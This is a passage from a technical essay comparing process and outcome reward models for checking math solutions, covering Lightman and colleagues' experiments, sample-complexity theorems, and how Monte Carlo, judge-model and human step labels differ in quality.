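Each evaluator then picked one of 500 candidate solutions to each test problem. The evaluators trained on process labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large PRM's outcome labels came second, and those trained on final-answer checks came last. Lightman and colleagues describe the process evaluators' lead as significant and the gap between the two outcome-trained groups as noticeable. They plot the mean and standard deviation over three repetitions with different random seeds, so the order does not depend on one lucky training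 run. The repetitions are less informative about the effect of the choice of test problems, because all three use the same ones.

Surprisingly, the final-answer series came last, even though the test also grades solutions by their final answers. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning passes the test, and only this series was trained to count such solutions as correct. The test doesn't reward sound reasoning directly, so that can't explain the PRM's lead.

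Lightman and colleagues say that the three series differ only in supervision, but their appendices suggest that the match was slightly less exact. They trained the PRMs for two passes through the data and the ORMs for one. The ORMs also made a prediction after every token, whereas the PRMs made one at the end of each step. A second pass improved the PRMs on small datasets, so it may account for part of their lead there. Its benefit shrank as the datasets grew, so it is a poor explanation for the lead at 200 solutions per problem. Repeating the experiment with the number of passes tuned separately for each series could easily settle this.

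### What the position of the first error adds

Because the labels stop at the first error, the only extra information the PRM gets is the position of that error in a flawed solution. If the first error in a five-step solution is equally likely to be at any step, knowing its position gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information.

Marking every step, instead of stopping at the first error, would widen the gap. A five-step solution with at least one error has 31 possible patterns of marks. If these are equally likely, identifying the right one gives about 5 bits. For a 20-step solution, locating only the first error gives 4.3 bits, while marking every step gives 20. Real errors are not spread this evenly, but the calculation shows how much stopping at the first error can reduce the PRM's advantage.

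The rule also keeps the human labelling effort similar for both kinds of label. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer to check against, a person can tell that a solution is wrong only by finding a mistake in it. Marking where the first mistake is then takes little extra work. So in a field without checkable answers, asking which kind of label works better for a given labelling budget is nearly the same as asking whether more detailed labels help.

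To see what the PRM still gains, suppose the generator writes four training solutions to the bakery problem and all of them are flawed.

| Solution | Steps up to the first error | Process labels | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 15 = 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 + 10 = 100 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 − 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 8 = 12 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 × 15 = 90; 90 − 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 8 = 10; 10 × 3 = 30; 30 + 5 = 35 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

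An ORM can fit its four labels perfectly by giving every solution to this problem a score of 0. The PRM has eleven labels, seven of them positive, and can fit them only by distinguishing 90 − 10 from 90 + 10 and 80 ÷ 8 = 10 from 80 ÷ 8 = 12. If a sound solution appears at test time, its first four steps match steps that had positive labels in the PRM's training data but a target of 0 in the training data of an ORM trained token by token.

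This is the credit-assignment problem, and it is worst on hard problems. If only 5% of the solutions to a problem are sound, an outcome label carries at most 0.29 bits on average, because the label is nearly always "wrong". Lightman and colleagues likewise argue that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so one more negative outcome label gives the ORM little information.

An ORM can still learn where errors are likely by comparing solutions to many problems. If sound solutions to other problems subtract discarded items and flawed ones add them, the ORM can learn to score the addition in solution B lower. The ORM in the DeepMind experiment evidently learned something like this, since its predictions often agreed with the process labels. An ORM can therefore recover some of what outcome labels leave out, but it needs more solutions to do so.

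### Choosing the outcome baseline

Replacing final-answer checks with the large PRM's verdicts changes both the source of the labels and what counts as a correct solution, while replacing those verdicts with process labels changes only how detailed the labels are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three series solve 52%, 55% and 60% of the test problems. The PRM trained on process labels then leads the usual kind of ORM by 8 points, with 5 from the added detail and 3 from the change in label source and in what counts as correct.

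Final-answer checks are the practical choice because developers already use them as outcome labels and they need no labeller. A developer who had a label for every step would reduce them to a single verdict only for an experiment. For a team that has free final-answer labels and is deciding whether to pay for step labels, the 8-point difference is the relevant one. If an ORM performs worse because its labels reward solutions that reach the right answer by luck, that is a real drawback of labelling by final answers.

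The argument for using the labeller's verdict is that final-answer checking accepts lucky solutions, an error unrelated to how detailed the labels are. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's verdicts the more relevant baseline because these better represent fields where lucky solutions are rarer than in MATH. But they call the choice unclear and invite readers to reach their own conclusions.

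To test the effect of label detail, the labeller's verdict is a better baseline than the final-answer series, which changes two things at once. The choice matters little on GSM8K, where lucky solutions are rare and the two baselines would have nearly identical labels. On Omni-MATH, they would give different labels to half of the solutions that a script accepts.

Once the step marks exist, training both baselines, as Lightman and colleagues did, takes little extra work and separates the two explanations for the PRM's lead. They attribute the gap between the outcome series to better labels for lucky solutions. Another possibility is that the large PRM's verdicts are easier for a small model to imitate, because they depend on visible features of the text, while a final-answer label may depend on a calculation the small model can't do. Removing the lucky solutions from the final-answer series'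 training set would help separate these two effects.

### Weak points of a shared labeller

Sharing a labeller ensures that the two kinds of label never contradict each other, but one kind may still be more accurate than the other. The problems below are inferences from how the design works, and Lightman and colleagues don't raise them.

The first problem is that the large PRM learned from human process labels, so both of the series it labels depend on process supervision, even the one with outcome labels. The experiment shows that passing on the position of the first error helps when the labeller has already examined every step. It doesn't show how well an ORM would do with labels from someone who judges only whole solutions.

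The large PRM may also be better at marking steps than at judging whole solutions, because it was trained only on steps. That would favour the process series. Its training solutions all came from the large generator, but the solutions it labelled here came from a small one, whose mistakes may look different.

A more serious problem is that mistakes about individual steps accumulate in the derived outcome label. Suppose that the labeller wrongly fails 2% of correct steps, independently of one another. A sound solution of $T$ steps then gets the wrong outcome label with probability

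$$1 - 0.98^{T},$$

which is 10% for five steps, 18% for ten and 33% for twenty. The process labels suffer much less. Of the labels that the PRM receives on these sound solutions, only 2% are wrong, although a false alarm also means that it gets no labels for the later steps. The labeller is the same, but the ORM learns from noisier labels, and the difference grows with the length of the solution.

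On flawed solutions, the effect can be reversed. Suppose a ten-step solution has one wrong step, the third, and the labeller misses a wrong step 20% of the time. The outcome label is wrong only if the labeller misses that error and marks the other nine steps correct, which happens about 17% of the time. A false alarm on any other step makes the outcome label right by accident, but a false alarm on the first or second step gives the PRM the wrong location for the error. Accumulated errors therefore harm the ORM most when many of the solutions are long and correct.

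The labeller's mistakes probably cluster in a few confusing solutions, which would make them accumulate more slowly than in this calculation. The low threshold has the opposite effect, because failing a step at a 20% probability of a negative label produces more false alarms, though it also catches more real errors.

The threshold can make the outcome label disagree with the labeller's own probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 15% chance of being wrong, every step passes and the solution gets a 1, although the product of the ten probabilities of being right is only 0.20. If one step has a 25% chance of being wrong and the other nine are certain to be right, the solution gets a 0, although the product is 0.75. Applying a threshold to the product to label whole solutions would remove this disagreement, but an outcome label of 1 would then no longer mean that every step passed.

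The gap between the first two series may therefore overstate the benefit of detail, although this doesn't change the order that Lightman and colleagues found, and the derived labels still beat final-answer checks. To test this, a researcher could have people judge a few hundred whole solutions and measure how often their verdicts match the derived labels at each solution length. The researcher could also move the threshold, for example to 10% and 40%, and see whether the gap between the evaluators changes.

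### A theorem in favour of outcome labels

The experiment shows that the ORM does worse with a given number of solutions, but not whether more data or better training could make up for the less detailed labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

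Their setting is reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. At each of $H$ steps, a policy observes a state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. For a language model, the policy is the generator and a trajectory is a solution. Each action receives a reward $r^*(s,a)$. Process data include every reward, while outcome data include only their total, $R$.

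The method is to guess the missing step rewards from the totals. From a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose sums fit best:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2,$$

where the outer sum covers all trajectories $\tau$ in the data. The learner then fills in the missing rewards with $\hat r$ and runs any algorithm that expects process data.

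Write $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the same quantity under the guessed rewards, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the policy that produced the data and $n$ for the number of trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

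The coverage assumption is that $C_{\text{sa}}$ is not too large. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often $\pi$ reaches a state and takes an action there to how often the data policy does. If $\pi$ takes an action in a state where the data policy never takes it, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Jia and colleagues show that coverage as measured by $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enough for outcome data. Earlier analyses suggested a much stronger condition, that the data policy must cover whole trajectories. For example, suppose the data policy chooses between two actions at random at every step, $\pi$ always takes the first, and the state records only the step number. At each step, $\pi$ takes the first action twice as often as the data policy, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. But over $H$ steps, $\pi$ produces its one trajectory $2^H$ times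 as often as the data policy does, which is 1,024 times for ten steps and over a million for twenty.

The proof is difficult because errors in the guessed rewards can cancel. If the guess is 0.4 too high at one step and 0.4 too low at a later one, the total is still right, but a new policy might encounter only the first error. Jia and colleagues rule this out for states that the data policy visits often. Such a state has many different beginnings and endings, and what happens after it does not depend on how the policy got there. If the accumulated error varied much between beginnings, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. The new policy could still encounter errors that don't cancel in rarely visited states, but it can visit those states at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the data policy does.

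The qualification "up to polynomial factors", which the ICML abstract by Jia and colleagues omits, can hide a large difference in practice. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact comparison. In the worst case, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with outcome labels, compared with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ in the known lower bound for process labels. For 20-step solutions, the extra factor of $H$ could mean twenty times as much data.

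### What the theorem means for trained verifiers

Jia and colleagues conclude that any experimental gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes. If so, a better way of training ORMs might close much of the gap. But the theorem doesn't predict that an ORM and a PRM trained on the same 200 solutions per problem will perform equally well, so the small-scale experiment doesn't contradict it.

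The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, but the derived outcome label in the same-labeller design is a product, because one wrong step makes it 0. Ren and Xie prove that no general guarantee is possible in this case. With an all-or-nothing outcome, any method that learns from a fixed dataset may need a number of trajectories that grows like $2^H$, even when $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound is more than 262,000 trajectories to get within 1/8 of the best policy.

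A lock with 20 two-way switches illustrates the difficulty. Random settings open it about once in a million attempts, so nearly every outcome label is 0 and reveals almost nothing. A label on each switch would reveal the combination after one attempt. Labels that stop at the first wrong switch would be far less useful, since an attempt reveals the correct position of the twentieth switch only if the first nineteen are right. On this lock, the stopping rule that Lightman and colleagues used would lose nearly all the advantage of process labels.

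Generators do much better than switches set at random. If each step is right 90% of the time, 35% of ten-step solutions have no errors, so the outcome labels are informative. At 50 steps, only 0.5% of solutions have no errors. All-or-nothing outcomes are therefore a minor obstacle on short school problems but could be a serious one on long, difficult problems.

Coverage is another reason for caution, because $C_{\text{sa}}$ can be enormous for a language model. In the example with two actions, it stays small because different trajectories pass through the same states. A language model's state is all the text so far, so solutions that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing token-by-token training, that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The bound still holds, and process supervision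 needs the same coverage in the worst case, so the theorem still implies that outcome and process supervision are similar, but it guarantees very little about either.

Best-of-N selection avoids much of this difficulty because it can make a solution at most N times as common as it is among the generator's own samples, or 500 times with 500 candidates. Poor coverage is thus unlikely to explain why the ORMs in the small-scale experiment did worse, since the training solutions and test candidates came from the same kind of generator. A better explanation is the learning difficulty in the bakery example, where the ORM gets four zeros and so has no contrast to learn from.

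The theorem also guarantees only that the guessed rewards give roughly the right average total for a policy, whereas a PRM has to get each step's reward right. If two steps always occur together, rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total as 0.9 and 0.1, so outcome data can't show which pair is correct. A model that divides the total wrongly between steps could still select good solutions but have a poor first-error F1.

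*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) has a theorem that is closer to the training of a verifier. It assumes a finite set of $|\mathcal H|$ candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and training solutions labelled with the position of the first faulty step. To find a verifier that passes sound solutions and stops at the right step in flawed ones, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

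$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\log|\mathcal H| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

solutions. With a million candidates and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, this is about 340 solutions. The standard bound for learning from whole-solution verdicts has the same form, but it guarantees only that the verdicts are right. In this idealised setting, process labels add the ability to locate errors without reducing the number of solutions that the guarantee for verdicts requires. The PRMs in the small-scale experiment were also better at selecting solutions, an advantage that these bounds don't predict. They cover any learner that finds a verifier consistent with its data, and say nothing about which one a neural network will find first.

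Jia and colleagues studied training a generator with the evaluator's scores as rewards. They show that a step's *advantage*, the change it makes to the expected outcome under some fixed policy, is a valid process reward because maximising it leads to the same best policy. Using the expected outcome itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy. In the bakery solution, the value targets 7/8, 7/8 and 1/8 give the second step an advantage of 0 and the faulty third step an advantage of −6/8. Researchers comparing rewards for training should therefore check whether the step scores are values or changes in value.

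The equivalence also weakens when the learner collects its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a single data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the learner sees only outcomes, and roughly quadratically if it sees the reward for each step.

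Some experimental evidence suggests that the training method is part of the problem. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generative verifier that writes out its checking, gives a verdict on each step and then judges the whole solution. The reward depended only on whether the final judgement was right. Training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised first-error F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2 for one model with four billion parameters and from 63.8 to 77.7 for another. An evaluator can therefore get much better at locating errors without training on step labels.

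Both models could already find many errors before this training, so the outcome labels may mainly have taught them to use an existing skill more reliably. Fan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let $D$ be the outcome label, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the written checking, $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts writing, and $P_e$ the error rate of the final judgement. Then

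$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the written checking carries about the step labels. The right side has three terms: the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty that corresponds to the remaining error rate, and the uncertainty about the outcome once the step labels are known. Lucky solutions increase the last term and weaken the bound. The last term is zero when the outcome label is derived from the step marks, as in the same-labeller design.

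Even then, the bound is easy to meet. If the outcome is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand and the final judgement is wrong 5% of the time, the written checking must carry at least 0.71 bits about the step labels. A text containing only the word "right" or "wrong" can meet this requirement, because the verdict carries information about the steps. The evidence that the verifier locates errors comes from its ProcessBench scores. Testing whether process labels would have helped it further would require repeating the same reinforcement learning with an added reward for the step verdicts.

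## Changing only where the step labels come from

A researcher can measure how much the source of step labels matters by labelling one set of solutions in several ways and training a PRM on each set of labels, with the same backbone and training procedure. The usual sources are people, Monte Carlo labelling and judge labelling. The definition of a good step differs between these sources, so the PRMs may differ even if no labeller makes a mistake.

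### Three labelling procedures

Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to label each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, so a step with a correct result can be negative if its calculation is long and unexplained. The neutral label let the researchers decide later how to treat ambiguous steps, and they got the best results by counting them as good.

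At first, the annotators labelled several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and produced only about 5% of the data. For the rest, annotators read whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step. In each of ten rounds, the researchers mixed in 10 to 20 problems whose mistakes they had already marked, and dropped annotators whose work declined too much. They collected 1,085,590 labels and used the 800,000 that remained for training after removing the quality-control labels and those from tasks that an annotator could not complete.

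Other instructions define a bad step differently. Under the criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025), a correct step also counts as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort. But a step that leads in the wrong direction is acceptable as long as the approach is logical, and a good step can correct an earlier mistake. Two careful annotators could therefore disagree about the same step if they had different instructions.

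In Monte Carlo labelling, the language model that finishes the partial solutions is called the *completer*. If $c_t$ of its $K$ completions from step $t$ reach the reference answer, the hard label $h_t$ and the soft label $s_t$ that Wang and colleagues define are

$$h_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c_t = 0\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_t = \frac{c_t}{K}.$$

Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for convenience, because a language model can learn to output one of two marker words without any change to its design. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba tried both hard and soft labels, with eight completions per step, and removed every step after the first one with no successful completions. In their first experiments, both kinds of label gave a first-error F1 of 40.2.

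To label steps with a judge model, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs. They told the model to check the paragraphs in order, recalculating where necessary, and to explain any error and how to correct it. The model had to stop after the first error and give the verdict "Incorrect".

If the person and the judge both catch the faulty division, the bakery solution that ends in 31 gets these labels:

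| Labeller | What makes a step good | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Person | It is correct, reasonable and easy to verify | 1, 1, 0 |
| Judge | The judge model finds no error in it | 1, 1, 0 |
| Monte Carlo, hard | At least one completion reaches 25 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Monte Carlo, soft | A larger share of completions reaches 25 | 7/8, 7/8, 1/8, 0 |

### How eight completions can mislabel a step

If the completer succeeds from a step with probability $p$, independently each time, the hard label is 0 with probability

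$$(1-p)^K.$$

If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a sound step in a very hard problem, all eight completions fail with probability $0.95^8$, so the label is wrong about 66% of the time. If the completer recovers from a wrong step in an easier problem 20% of the time, at least one of eight completions succeeds with probability $1-0.8^8$, so the label is wrong about 83% of the time.

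| Rule for calling a step good | Sound step marked wrong | Wrong step marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 8 | 66% | 83% |
| At least 2 successes in 8 | 94% | 50% |
| At least 1 success in 16 | 44% | 97% |
| At least 1 success in 32 | 19% | 99.9% |

Sampling more completions makes the sound step likely to pass, but it also makes the wrong step almost certain to pass. A stricter threshold makes both less likely to pass. Soft labels don't solve the problem either, because they average 0.05 for the sound step and 0.20 for the wrong one. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would score the wrong step higher, however many completions the researcher sampled.

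False alarms also accumulate over a solution. Suppose a correct five-step solution to a hard problem gets easier to finish with each step, with success rates of 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. The chance that every step gets at least one success in eight tries is 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the labels mark an error in a correct solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million samples. Both best-of-8 accuracy and first-error F1 fell as the threshold rose, so they recommend labeling a step wrong only when every completion fails. This suggests that mislabeling correct steps did more harm in their data than mislabeling wrong ones. The best threshold could be higher with a completer that recovers from mistakes more often.

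A low success rate means different things on different problems, so several methods compare it with another rate instead of a fixed threshold. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *STEPWISER* that the usual rule treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it and labels the step good if the ratio exceeds a threshold. In the bakery solution, the ratio is 1 for the second step and 0.14 for the faulty third step, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch the error.

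The ratio is undefined when the earlier rate is zero. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which uses a relative rule for models that write software tests, switches to a fixed threshold of 0.5 in that case and for the first step. With only eight completions, a ratio is also sensitive to chance, and the count can easily drop from 6 to 3 after a sound step.

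Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compare each step with the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which they estimate from 64 or 128 fresh solutions. If $q$ is that rate, the label for a step shortly before the apparent first error becomes

$$\min\!\left(\frac{s_t}{q},\,1\right).$$

They apply this to the two steps before the first one with no successes, because they found that completers' results often put an error slightly too late. If the completer solves the bakery problem 7 times in 8, the faulty third step gets a label of 0.14 instead of 1, and the sound second step keeps its 1. Ding and colleagues also leave out problems that the completer seldom solves, because completions from a sound step are most likely to all fail on those problems.

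Changing the labelling rule also changes the balance between steps labelled correct and incorrect. Xiong and colleagues found that the one-success rule marked 70.2% of one small generator's steps as correct. A generative judge trained on these labels with reinforcement learning could earn most of its reward by calling nearly every step correct, so they discarded positive examples until the two classes were equal. In a comparison of label sources, a difference in class balance could therefore be mistaken for a difference in label quality. Researchers should report the balance for each source and ideally repeat the training with equal proportions.

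### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources. They applied Monte Carlo and judge labels to the same 860,000 problem-solution pairs and took human labels from PRM800K. They also trained a PRM on the Monte Carlo data released by Wang and colleagues.

| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, data from Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
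| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 accuracy is an average over seven benchmarks, and first-error F1 is an average over the four parts of ProcessBench. The two measures rank the three main sources in opposite orders, partly because best-of-8 accuracy counts a right answer as correct even when the reasoning is faulty. All four PRMs had lower best-of-8 accuracy than majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

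Only the comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels on the Qwen data is controlled, because the problems, solutions and backbone are the same. The PRM trained on judge labels had an average F1 on ProcessBench 6.4 points higher than the Monte Carlo PRM, but it did worse on the GSM8K part, where it scored 60.9 against 74.0. On Omni-MATH it scored 36.1 against 19.8.

This is roughly what the calculation for eight completions predicts. On easy problems, the completer nearly always succeeds from a sound step, so a step with no successes is probably wrong. On hard problems, many sound steps also have no successes, so they get labeled as wrong. The Monte Carlo PRM seems to have learned from these incorrect labels, because it passed only 41.3% of sound solutions on the OlympiadBench part of the test, while the judge PRM passed 97.1%.

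False alarms also lower scores on flawed solutions, because a PRM that flags a sound step before the first error gets no credit. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo PRM found the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and the judge PRM in 24.7%. Part of the judge PRM's advantage may therefore come from the choice of completer. A completer that solved more Olympiad problems would produce fewer false alarms, although it would also recover from more errors.

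The human labels gave the best F1, but this comparison isn't controlled. PRM800K contains different problems, and its solutions come from a different generator and are mostly wrong but convincing. The sample sizes may also be in different units. Annotators labelled only 101,599 solutions before any were removed, so the 264,000 samples can't all be different solutions.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the human labels covered only MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on them did best on the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Careful labelling could explain this, and so could a training set with many convincing errors. A researcher could test these explanations by relabelling the solutions in PRM800K, once with completions and once with a judge, and training a PRM on each set of labels. This would require no new human labelling.

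| Contrast | What is the same | What differs besides the labeller | F1 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and Monte Carlo, Qwen data | Problems, solutions, backbone | Use of reference answers, definition of a good step | Judge ahead by 6.4 |
| Human and judge | Backbone | Problems, generator, selection of solutions, amount of data | Human ahead by 10.0 |
| Human and Monte Carlo, Qwen data | Backbone | Problems, generator, selection of solutions, amount of data | Human ahead by 16.4 |
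| Two sets of Monte Carlo labels | Backbone, one-success rule | Problems, generator, completer, amount of data | Qwen data ahead by 11.2 |

Zhang and colleagues take the difference between the two Monte Carlo sets as a sign that more data still helps. That may be true, but Wang and colleagues used an older and weaker completer, LLemma-7B, which could explain much of the gap even if the amount of data had no effect.

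Monte Carlo labels can do better than the 40.1 that plain hard labels reached. With the same backbone, Ding and colleagues reached an F1 of 56.8 by training on 101,000 samples that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had both written and completed. This is about the same as the human-labelled PRM, with less data and a small completer. Their problems and solutions differ from those in both Qwen datasets, so the score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the better labelling rule.

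### Keeping only the labels on which two sources agree

The Qwen team's results suggested that completions and a judge fail in different ways, so Zhang and colleagues combined the two through consensus filtering. This method keeps a solution only when both agree on where the first error is. In the bakery solution, the hard Monte Carlo labels place the error in step 4 and the judge places it in step 3, so the filter discards it.

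A PRM trained on the remaining 40% of samples had a much higher first-error F1 than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same as one trained on all the judge labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed.

Agreement between labellers can be informative even when each is often wrong. Suppose two labellers each give the right verdict on 60% of five-step solutions. There are six possible verdicts, one for an error in each step and one for no error. Assume the labellers' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the five wrong verdicts. Both are then right on 36% of solutions, and they agree on the same wrong verdict on about 3%. The filter therefore keeps 39% of the solutions, and 92% of those have the right label.

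Real labellers miss some of the same errors, so the improvement is probably smaller. If a solution reaches the correct answer despite a subtle error, every completion from its last step has the correct answer, and a judge can easily overlook the error too. The completers and the judge in the Qwen experiment also came from the same model family and may have learned similar mistakes.

The filter keeps only solutions on which the Monte Carlo and judge labels agree, so comparing the filtered set with the full judge-labelled set tests which solutions to train on, not which labels to use. The missing control is a PRM trained on a random 40% of the judge-labelled solutions. If it also matched the full set, the discarded 60% would have been unnecessary, whereas a worse result would suggest that the filter's choice of solutions mattered. The filter can also change the mix of solution lengths, which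 a random sample would preserve.

Filtering also affected the choice between hard and soft labels. Zhang and colleagues filtered three million samples and kept half. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels below 1 for sound steps make good and bad steps harder to tell apart. Comparing label formats on noisy data could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the format doesn't matter.

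Both sources can be completers, with no judge involved. *Athena* (2025), which works with problems that combine text and images, keeps process labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. The weak completer tends to fail after correct but difficult steps, while the strong one tends to reach the right answer even after wrong steps. Requiring agreement should remove many labeling mistakes of both types, and the PRM doesn't inherit any ability from a judge.

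### When a better PRM is a copy of the judge

A label from a judge model reflects some of that model's skill at finding errors. If a small PRM improves after training on such labels, the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Ding and colleagues make this argument about filtering with large judges, so they don't compare their method directly with PRMs trained with help from such judges.

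On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the Qwen experiment, has a first-error F1 of 61.2 when prompted to check the solutions itself. The 7-billion-parameter backbone scores 19.9 when prompted the same way. Training the backbone on the judge's labels raised its F1 to 46.5. But training it on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions raised its F1 to 40.1, so most of the improvement doesn't require a judge.

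Completions also pass on a model's ability, but it is the ability to solve problems, while a judge passes on the same ability that ProcessBench measures. This matters much more for a claim about the labelling method, since a better judge would change the result, than for a team choosing an evaluator to deploy, which can use whatever teacher works best. In the same tests, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 as a judge. Labels from a judge that strong might well beat those in PRM800K.

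The same problem affects comparisons with an ORM. If judge labels train the PRM and final-answer checks train the ORM, only the PRM learns from the judge. The same-labeller design avoids this by reducing the judge's step labels to one verdict per solution and training the ORM on those verdicts.

Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because some PRMs outperform their judge. Zhang and colleagues trained their final 7-billion-parameter PRM on the 1.5 million samples left after filtering. Its F1 of 73.5 was 12.3 points above that of the judge that had checked every label. The completions seem to have removed some of the judge's mistakes, although the paper reports no PRM trained on judge labels alone at that scale.

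Ding and colleagues ran a closer test, in which they filtered two sets of Monte Carlo labels with the same judge, QwQ-32B, and trained on 100,000 samples from each. The F1 was 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with their own cleaner labels. Since the judge and the amount of data were the same, the 8.3-point gain must come from the Monte Carlo side of the pipeline, through either better labels or a better choice of solutions.

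*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge more narrowly, to check whether each successful completion reached the answer by explicitly correcting the step under review. Those that did are no longer counted as successes. In the bakery solution, the only successful completion from step 3 redoes the division. Once the judge spots this, the count falls from 1 to 0 and the step gets the right label.

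Xie and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same 128,000 solutions, one with ordinary hard labels and one with corrected labels. Using the same solutions makes this a controlled test of label quality. First-error F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the corrected labels. The success rates printed beside these figures imply about 31 and 47, so the real gain may be slightly larger. The PRM trained on corrected labels also did better than the judge that corrected them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scores 36.8 on ProcessBench in tests by Ding and colleagues.

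Anyone who reports a gain from judge labels should also report the judge's own score on the same test, next to the PRM's. Using one model as both completer and judge would remove another difference between the two methods. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger judge would show how much the result depends on the judge.

### Checking the labels before training on them

An audit compares a sample of the labels with human labels for the same steps. It costs far less than having people label a whole training set, and it can expose a bad completer or an unclear instruction before either affects a PRM. The findings of published audits vary widely.

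| Audit | Labels checked | What counts as agreement | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Monte Carlo, GSM8K, four completions | Same label for a step | 86% |
| Xie and colleagues | Monte Carlo, PRM800K, seven completers | Same label for a step | 61.0% to 66.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | Monte Carlo, ProcessBench, two completers | Same first error in a solution | 43.8% and 48.2% |
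| *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* | Automatic labels, software tests | Same label for a step | 89.8% |

These percentages are hard to compare because their units differ. If each of five labels in a solution is right 86% of the time, independently, all five are right in only 47% of solutions. So the high figure from Wang and colleagues is compatible with the low ones from Ding and colleagues, even without accounting for GSM8K being easier than most of ProcessBench. Since a PRM's training data usually stop at the first error, agreement on where that error occurs is the more useful figure.

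In PRM800K as a whole, 73.1% of steps are correct. If the steps Xie and colleagues checked have a similar mix, someone who labelled every step as correct would agree with the annotators more often than any of the seven completers did.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

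$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

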